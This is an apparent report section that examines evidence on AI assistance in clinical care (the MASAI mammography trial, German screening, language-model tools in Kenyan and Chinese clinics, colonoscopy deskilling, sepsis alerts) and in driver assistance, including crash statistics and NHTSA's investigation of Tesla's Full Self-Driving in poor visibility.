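Some evidence suggests that experience helps. The Drive's *Drivers New to Automated Assists More Often Missed a Giant Teddy Bear* describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, in which a large teddy bear repeatedly passed the participants' cars. Nearly all the drivers who were used to Level 2 systems noticed it. More than twice as many first-time users failed to remember the bear as drivers in either of the other two groups. But experienced users may differ from newcomers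 in other ways, and noticing an odd sight is easier than recognising that the car won't brake. With practice, drivers could find a heartbeat on the instrument panel easier to read, or become so used to it that they no longer look at it.

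## Clinical trials and records of routine care

Unlike experiments with prepared cases or simulators, clinical trials and records of routine care cover real patients, whom researchers can follow for months or years.

### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI was the first completed randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to either AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the program's score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination, and the program marked suspicious areas. Kristina Lång of Lund University led the trial, which the Swedish government and cancer organisations funded.

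The figures on readings, recalls and detected cancers below come from Hernström and colleagues, and the rest from Gommers and colleagues.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
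| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with only seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. This should save time, but nobody timed the readings. The interim report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening...* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), estimated the saving by assuming that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At that rate, the full trial saved about 970 hours. The true figure would be lower if radiologists took longer over each examination when they worked alone or had marks to check.

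Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Diagnosing one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond where they began. The extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers in the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless. Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that the nine extra cases of intermediate grade might include some overdiagnosis.

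The AI group's advantage in detected cancers grew during the trial, from 20% after about 80,000 women to 29% at the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more as they saw the results of their recalls. That would fit the laboratory finding that people use AI better when they get feedback, but the increase could also be due to chance.

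### Why the trial does not prove a 12% reduction

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The widely reported 12% reduction comes from the ratio of these rates, 0.88, but the difference is about 11 women. If the two procedures were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about four times in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

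MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the new procedure was better than the old one or acceptably close to it. Because AI-supported screening would save so many readings, the researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, so the trial met its goal. To show that AI-supported screening reduced interval cancers, the whole interval would have had to lie below 1.00. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

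The 20% limit is also a judgement about what is acceptable. At the rate in the standard group, it would allow three or four extra interval cancers for every 10,000 women screened. A screening programme with plenty of radiologists might reasonably find that increase unacceptable.

In Cebu Daily News' *AI helps doctors spot breast cancer in scans*, Stephen Duffy, an emeritus professor of cancer screening in London who took no part in the trial, said it added to the evidence that AI-assisted screening is safe. He objected to the claim that it reduced interval cancers, because the fall was not significant, and called for further follow-up to see whether the standard group "catches up".

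His second point matters because the AI group had more cancers in total, about 420 compared with 355 in the standard group, counting both interval cancers and those found at screening. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, so the standard group probably had more undiagnosed cancers when the follow-up ended. If later screening rounds find those cancers and close the gap, the AI led to earlier diagnoses. If the gap never closes, some of the extra cancers in the AI group were probably overdiagnosed.

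The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), unlike the fall in interval cancers. But sensitivity rises when screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers don't fall. If the AI group had had its 338 detected cancers but the standard group's 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the extra cancers found at screening, including any that were overdiagnosed. Sensitivity was also higher with AI for women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are harder to read, at 71.1% compared with 60% without AI (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

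Some features of the interval cancers are encouraging. The AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 compared with 89), larger than 2 cm (38 compared with 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues reported these figures descriptively, without testing a hypothesis. The categories also overlap, so the three differences are not independent evidence.

News coverage often overstated the results. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* reported that the AI reduced interval cancers and improved patients' outcomes. In the same article, Lång said more cautiously that reducing interval cancers would probably benefit patients, because the rate of these cancers is a good stand-in for breast cancer deaths. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes the 12% reduction as non-significant.

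### Triage, scores and marks

The interim figures give some clues to how much each part of the AI-supported procedure contributed:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 | One |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | One |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | Two |

Triage accounts for the reduction in readings, but it can hardly explain the extra cancers detected, because it removed the second radiologist from 92% of examinations and gave no examination more readers than before. Triage probably caused few cancers to be missed, since those examinations contained only about 15% of the cancers found in the AI group. This isn't certain, because a lone radiologist may have missed some.

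Other studies also suggest that triage mainly saves work. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that triage left cancer detection almost unchanged (ratio 1.02, interval 0.98 to 1.07). This is partly because researchers chose the thresholds to keep detection at its previous level.

AI triage could reduce human reading much more than it did in MASAI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective Norwegian study in which AI reads every examination first and sends only the high-risk ones to a radiologist, so no radiologist would look at the rest. This could reduce human reading by about 70%, but it would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

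The marks more likely explain the extra cancers detected, because they can draw attention to something a radiologist has overlooked. In two American studies in the meta-analysis, radiologists working alone saw AI marks as they read, and the detection ratio was 1.31 (interval 0.90 to 1.91), which is only weak evidence of an increase. A larger Korean study, AI-STREAM, tested a detection aid in a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the aid and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls.

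The score may have helped too. Radiologists in MASAI could see it from the start, and Lång and colleagues wanted it to influence them. A radiologist may look harder and recall more readily when she knows that one in 14 women in a group has cancer, and she may be less inclined to recall a healthy woman for a harmless shadow when the figure is one in 5,000. The instruction to recall women in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm may also have had an effect.

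A trial could separate these effects by assigning women to four groups: triage with the scores and marks hidden, marks with two radiologists for everyone, both triage and marks, or neither. It would have to be even larger than MASAI to compare the groups reliably. How AI and radiologists are combined does seem to matter, though. Hernström and colleagues cite studies in Sweden and Hungary in which one radiologist with AI found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists without it. Those studies used different software, which might also explain the smaller gain.

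### Screening in Germany and the UK

The German PRAIM study examined AI in routine screening on a much larger scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023. Two radiologists read each examination, as is normal in Germany, but they could choose whether to use AI software from the company Vara. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used it.

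The software labelled clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net": if a radiologist cleared an examination the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert showed her where to look and prompted her to reconsider. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, an adjusted increase of 17.6%. Slightly fewer women were recalled in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of those in the AI group.

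PRAIM supports the idea that AI can increase detection without triage to a single reader. Unlike MASAI, it also provides information about the order of events, because each safety-net alert appeared after a radiologist had already cleared the woman. The second radiologist might still have found some of those 204 cancers without the alert.

PRAIM's comparison is weaker than MASAI's because the women weren't randomly assigned to groups. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and they could see which examinations it had labelled as normal. The researchers adjusted for the software's prediction and for which radiologists read the examination, but adjustment can remove only the differences they measured. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara. The published results don't include interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so they don't show whether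 the extra detection reduced them.

The two studies also come from different screening programmes. German radiologists recalled nearly 4% of women, almost twice the proportion in Sweden. An AI system that helps cautious radiologists clear more healthy women might be less useful to radiologists who already recall few.

The UK's EDITH trial is to include nearly 700,000 women at about 30 sites. It will test whether AI can help one specialist do work that now requires two, but results are not yet available. In *"Real potential but not a quick fix"*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

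Software can also change during a long trial. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the two versions were almost the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A hospital that buys the new version can't assume it will reproduce MASAI's results exactly.

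### Language models in clinics

A language model can comment on a whole consultation, whereas a mammography program looks for one disease in one kind of image. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of such a model by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.

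The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's electronic record as the clinician filled it in. At set points, such as after the clinician entered a diagnosis, it returned one of three signals. Green meant it had found no problem. Yellow offered advice that the clinician could open or ignore. Only red, for the most serious concerns, interrupted her work and required her to read the advice before continuing, and even then she made the decision.

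Independent physicians reviewed the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so a diagnostic error rate of 25%, for example, would fall to 21%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a study has to be very large to detect an improvement in recovery.

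The physicians judged written records, and AI Consult could prompt a clinician to write down a symptom that she had asked about anyway. Her record would then look better even though the patient's care was the same. Both organisations also had an interest in a good result.

Early on, clinicians often left the tool's red warnings unresolved. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool, measured how clinicians used it and gave them feedback, and the share of visits that ended with a red warning fell. The study's results therefore reflect both the tool and this support, and a clinic that only installed the software might not get the same benefit.

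A chatbot can also help before the doctor meets the patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of PreA, a chatbot based on an OpenAI model, at two hospitals in western China. Many patients there see a specialist without a referral, so the specialist starts with almost no information. PreA asked patients about their symptoms and history, then wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers came mainly from Chinese universities and hospitals, and one affiliation was with the technology company Tencent.

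The trial randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go without it. The final analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Staff help made no significant difference, so the table compares only the patients who used PreA alone with those who went without it.

| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
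| Patients' rating of ease of communication (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Doctors' rating of the report's help in coordinating care (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Consultations were 29% shorter with PreA. Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each of its reports, compared with about 4 seconds for the reports in the group without PreA. Even with the extra reading, they saved a little over a minute per patient. Patients spent an average of three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time answering questions or seeing the doctor rose from about 4.4 to 6.7 minutes. This may still be worthwhile in a crowded hospital, especially if patients use the chatbot while they wait.

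The ratings warrant some caution because patients knew whether they had used PreA, and the doctors' reports for the group without it contained only the patient's age and sex. Almost any summary of the patient's symptoms would have been more useful. The main outcomes were time and experience, so the trial doesn't show whether patients got better diagnoses or recovered sooner.

To check whether doctors simply copied the chatbot, Tao and colleagues tested whether a computer could tell the notes of doctors who had seen PreA's reports from the notes of those who hadn't. It did little better than guessing, which they consider compelling evidence against direct copying. The result suggests that PreA had no large, systematic effect on what doctors wrote, but a doctor could still have followed a few wrong suggestions without changing the general pattern. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the doctors' in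 about two-thirds of the cases examined. Without a group in which PreA produced reports that doctors couldn't see, as in the Madrid experiment with simulated patients, it's impossible to tell how much of that agreement the reports caused.

### When clinicians have to work without the AI

Using AI may also affect how well clinicians work without it. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for this effect because it has a standard measure of a doctor's performance, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI software can outline possible growths on the video as the doctor moves the camera. In two randomised trials cited by *Augmentation or erosion?*, such software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients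 later developed cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite situation. Four Polish centres introduced detection software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with examinations done without AI in the three months after it. All 19 doctors were experienced.

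| Period | AI used | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI was available | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI became available | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI became available | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors who had become used to the software may have searched less carefully without it. This explanation fits Bainbridge's warning about operators who lose practice, although three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but come to rely on the software to direct their attention. If so, a few weeks without it might restore their performance.

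Detection may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to the doctors' skill. The centres carried out 1,382 of these examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The last row of the table gives some support to these explanations. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it three months earlier, although the randomised trials suggest that AI should have improved detection. Something else may therefore have lowered detection in both groups. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, such as age and sex, but a before-and-after study can't rule out the effect of other differences.

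A convincing replication would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them work without it. If only those who had used AI got worse, changes in patients or workload could not explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which searched for studies up to August 2026, still bases its account of this decline on the Polish study alone. It says the wider evidence that reliance on AI impairs performance comes from single studies or weak designs. The Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to monitor how well their doctors work without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI causes lasting loss of skill.

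### Alerts that are usually wrong

Some hospital software runs in the background and interrupts staff when it predicts a problem. Epic, an American supplier of electronic medical records, offers a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An early warning could save lives because sepsis needs quick treatment. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records from the University of Michigan's hospital.

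The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.50 of guessing. Epic had reported figures of 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold that the researchers examined, the results for every 1,000 hospital stays were roughly as follows:

| | Patient developed sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis, and the model missed two-thirds of the patients who did. The one-in-eight figure counts each patient only once, so nurses will see many more false alarms if the software repeats the alert whenever the score is high.

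The Michigan study measured the model's accuracy, not how staff responded to it. Research on other alerts shows that clinicians can become less likely to accept them as they receive more, which researchers call alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. Their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats.

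If seven in eight such alerts are false, a busy nurse may be right to ignore one and look first at a patient who seems ill. But she may also ignore the true ones. The hospital would then be paying for the system without benefiting from it, and staff might become quicker to dismiss alerts from better software.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss more cases of sepsis. Reducing both errors would require a model that better distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it. MASAI's flag for the highest-risk examinations shows how much better discrimination can help. In the interim analysis, it appeared on 12 in every 1,000 examinations, and radiologists found cancer in 28% of the women flagged. The Epic model gave alerts about 15 times as often, and the proportion that were correct was less than half as high. Penda's tool interrupted clinicians only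 for red warnings, but this approach depends on the model's ability to tell serious problems from minor ones.

### How clinicians used the score

Random assignment lets a trial like MASAI measure well how a whole procedure affects recalls, cancers and workload, but it doesn't show whether clinicians followed the AI in the right cases. The best clue in MASAI is how radiologists responded to the recall instruction for women in the top 1%. In the interim analysis, they recalled only 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

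The radiologists didn't follow the flag automatically. If they had also recalled the other 301 women, total recalls would have risen by about a third. But they were right to clear those women only if few had cancer, and the interim analysis came too early to count cancers diagnosed later.

Lång and colleagues cite retrospective research in which the same version of the software gave 45% of interval cancers the top score of 10. If that share held in MASAI, about 37 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group would have been in women with the top score, whose mammograms two radiologists had read and cleared. The real number was probably lower, because radiologists who could see the scores and marks would have caught some of these cancers at screening. Any that remained could be cases of underreliance, although a high score doesn't prove that the cancer was visible on the image.

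In MASAI, radiologists turned on the marks only after a first reading, so the trial could easily have measured reliance more directly. If the software had recorded their decisions before and after they turned on the marks, researchers could have counted how often the marks led radiologists to find a cancer or recall a healthy woman, and how often radiologists dismissed a correct warning. The outcomes that Lång and colleagues list for the trial cover only the final decisions.

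Such records would still not show whether the score itself was useful, because every radiologist reading for the AI group could see it. To test that, a trial would have to keep the triage and marks the same and randomly vary what radiologists saw: no score, the score from 1 to 10, or a calibrated probability such as "about 1 in 14".

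## Crash records and official investigations of driver assistance

Evidence about driver assistance on real roads comes from crash records, insurance claims and official investigations. It covers two kinds of system. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) back up a person who is driving, while Level 2 assistance drives the car and the person is supposed to supervise.

### Crash rates with each kind of system

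The largest study of automatic emergency braking (AEB) comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It combined carmakers' equipment records with police crash reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. According to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), AEB cut front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. Versions designed to detect pedestrians and cyclists cut frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9%.

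Insurance data show a similar benefit. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister body of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared bundles of features on Mazdas built between 2015 and 2023. According to Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026), the simplest bundle had only AEB, and the fullest added features such as pedestrian detection, adaptive cruise control and lane departure warning. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026) reports that claims fell by up to 39%. The average claim cost more, partly because sensors are expensive to replace and partly because there were fewer cheap claims from low-speed crashes.

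The results for Level 2 systems are much weaker. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, studied police-reported crashes of Nissan Rogues and BMWs in 17 American states. The table shows IIHS's (2024) summary of the results for the Rogue, whose Level 2 system is called ProPILOT Assist.

| Equipment | Crash rate compared with cars without such features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and AEB | 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes |
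| Collision warning, AEB and adaptive cruise control | 54% fewer front-to-rear crashes |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes |
| Lane departure prevention | No significant change in lane departure crashes |
| Lane departure prevention and ProPILOT Assist | 44% fewer lane departure crashes |

Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had lower crash rates than those with only the other features, but something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. Cicchino found the same difference on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom switch the system on. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only when the car is following another vehicle. One possible explanation is the headlights, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones, and the difference in crash rates was largest in the dark.

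HLDI had earlier taken insurance claims for the Rogue as early evidence that ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, though it said it didn't know how. Cicchino's check on slow roads is a good reason to doubt that interpretation. The BMW system had no significant effect on lane departure crashes on any type of road.

None of this shows that Level 2 assistance makes driving more dangerous. Cicchino cites a study that found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, the company's Level 2 system. She also cites a field study in which hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. The Rogues and BMWs were five to eleven years old when IIHS published its results, and newer systems may do better.

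In April 2026, Claims Journal reported that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had concluded that hands-free driving systems, such as Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, do not improve safety. The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it can't order a recall.

### What can distort the comparison

Cicchino notes that Americans drove 26% of their miles on interstates in 2021, but only 10% of crashes happened there. A mile on an interstate therefore had about a third as many crashes as a mile elsewhere. If drivers switched on a system only on interstates, it would appear to cut crashes per mile by about two-thirds even if it did nothing. Researchers who adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for motorway driving found a smaller difference between driving with and without its Autopilot system than the company had reported.

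Comparing all cars that have a system with all those that don't creates the opposite problem, because it can hide a real benefit. Suppose a Level 2 system prevented half the crashes that would have happened while it was on, and owners used it for half their interstate miles. If 10% of their crashes would otherwise have happened on interstates, their total would fall by only 2.5%. A drop that small could easily go undetected among thousands of claims for car park bumps. Cicchino reduced this problem by looking only at the types of crash and road where the systems should help most.

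Neither PARTS nor IIHS knew whether a feature was on at the time of a crash. This matters less for AEB, because most drivers leave it on all the time. Drivers have to switch on a Level 2 system for each trip, and most do so only occasionally.

Cars with these features also tend to be newer. According to Collision Repair Mag, the share of cars with forward collision warning rose from 12.8% in model year 2015 to 94% in model year 2023, so a comparison of all cars with and without it would largely compare new cars with old ones. Cicchino adjusted for model year, state, and the driver's age and sex, but these adjustments can't remove every difference between people who buy optional equipment and people who don't.

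The effects of features sold together are also hard to separate. BMWs with adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than BMWs without any of the features, while those with only collision warning and AEB had 13% fewer. The extra reduction may not be due to cruise control, because Cicchino found that the cars with it also had a better version of AEB, which used a camera as well as radar.

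### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Crash rates don't explain why a supervised system fails. One possible reason is that the car doesn't detect when glare, fog or dust has made its cameras unreliable, or doesn't warn the driver in time. NHTSA has been investigating this in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that also works on city streets.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents that the agency still had to analyse. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, such an upgrade means that investigators have found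 enough to suggest a real and significant safety problem. NHTSA can still conclude that there is no defect.

Four things have to happen for a driver to avoid a crash when FSD can no longer see properly:

1. Software has to recognise that the camera images are no longer good enough. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and developed a "degradation detection system" for this purpose.
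2. The car has to alert the driver while there is still time to act.
3. The driver has to notice the alert and understand that she must take over.
4. She has to find the hazard and brake or steer.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or the car gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

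This is a failure to convey confidence. FSD estimates what is on the road, and it also needs to estimate how reliable that first estimate is. If dust hides a lorry, the first estimate may be an empty lane, and only the second can be used to warn the driver not to trust it. Without an alert, she can reasonably assume that the cameras are detecting what is ahead. She may notice fog herself, but she can't tell how much it is affecting the cameras, particularly if they have worked well in fog on earlier trips.

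A late alert helps little, because drivers in experiments took nearly three seconds on average to take over. NHTSA wrote in a 2 July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA's letter also asks for Tesla's reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. A driver who is watching the road could easily miss a silent yellow message on a screen. Tesla may have had a sensible reason, though, because if the message often appeared when the cameras were working well, drivers would have learned to ignore a loud red version.

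It also asked for the confidence value that triggers each alert, and for how many times the detection software was right and wrong. These figures would help show what needs fixing. If the software's confidence drops in fog but the threshold is too strict, Tesla could change the threshold and accept more false alarms. If its confidence stays high in fog, changing the threshold won't help, and Tesla would need better software or another sensor.

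### Tesla's position and its software change

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time, which is weaker than saying it would have prevented them. The update probably wouldn't have changed the other six. NHTSA is concerned about the updated system as well as the original, and in March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

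Tesla has also described a more fundamental remedy, a technique called direct photon counting. In an April 2025 earnings call cited in NHTSA's closing document for the preliminary evaluation (2026), the company said the technique eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If this is true, it could solve part of the problem, but the cameras may still be unable to see through thick dust. NHTSA has asked for the test results and for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of a camera-only system.

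The investigation covers Tesla's public statements because they, too, can affect how much drivers trust the car. In its July letter, NHTSA quotes 15 examples and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk, the chief executive, replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". A footnote on Tesla's website does state that drivers must actively supervise the system. NHTSA hasn't established that any of the drivers who crashed had seen these claims, but a driver who believed them would be more likely to feel reassured when the car gave no alert.

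Tesla was due to answer by 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those about alert thresholds and false detections. The public may not see the answers. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents then on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the analysis as still in progress.

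### How cars monitor their drivers

A timely alert is useful only if the driver is awake and ready to respond, which steering-wheel sensors and driver-facing cameras are meant to check. In 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards. Only one of the 14 systems it tested, on a Lexus, earned an "acceptable" rating, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024).

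The testers covered the camera lens or the driver's face and gave the driver's hands something else to do. A system should give an alert if this happens while it is on, and should refuse to start if the driver tries to switch it on. InsuranceNewsNet's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes the results:

| System | Camera or face covered | Hands |
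|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Immediate alert | Failed to detect that they were busy with another task |
| BMW | No reaction | Detected that they were off the wheel |
| Mercedes-Benz | No driver-monitoring camera | Detected that they were off the wheel |

A driver could fool each of these systems in a different way. She could look at her phone without a wheel sensor detecting it, or hold a cup of coffee out of view of a camera that watches only her face.

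Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to make sure drivers paid attention while using Autopilot. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi called for further action after NBC News identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), he asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers wearing hats or sunglasses to interfere with detection.

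The videos suggest that a driver can sleep while the car keeps going, although some people may have been pretending. They don't show how common this is. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports 1.48 million paid FSD users in the second quarter of 2026, and few of those who doze off would appear in an online video. A faked video could also attract a large audience.

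Tesla changed its monitoring again in November. The release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) say that the camera can now monitor attention more often when a driver wears a hat or sunglasses, which should make this kind of evasion harder. They also say that monitoring is less strict in the faster driving profiles. It seems that it should be stricter there, because drivers have less time to react at higher speeds. The same update added a live picture of what FSD plans to do, which might help a driver notice an obstacle that the car has missed.

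Better driver monitoring would not solve the visibility problem, because a driver in fog may be awake and watching the road and still not know that she has to act. This was true of some of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track.

### The house in Texas

First reports about a system's role in a crash can be wrong. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving assistance system was on, and early headlines said he had been using Autopilot. But *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, as saying that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached 73 mph.

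The driver and Tesla both had an interest in the answer, since the driver could face blame for the death and Tesla sells the system. In July, investigators from the NTSB, which had no such stake, confirmed that the driver had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). The finding rules out the possibility that FSD drove the car into the house on its own, but it doesn't explain why the driver pressed the accelerator. He might have mistaken it for the brake, for example, or misunderstood what the car was doing.

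Crash databases can also leave it unclear whether the driver or the system was in control. In its visibility investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on within the 15 seconds before impact. This rule sensibly includes crashes where the system switched off one second before impact, since the driver would have had no time to take over. But it can also include crashes where the driver had been in control for ten seconds. An entry marked "engaged" is therefore a reason to examine the vehicle's data, but it doesn't prove that the system caused the crash.

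On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not yet confirmed his account, but if it is true, both the driving software and the driver monitoring failed.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

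In the United States, carmakers can sell a Level 2 system without NHTSA's approval, but the agency can act afterwards if it finds a defect. European countries require approval first. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers these systems, requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate its warnings if not. Since July 2026, the EU's General Safety Regulation has also required all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers.

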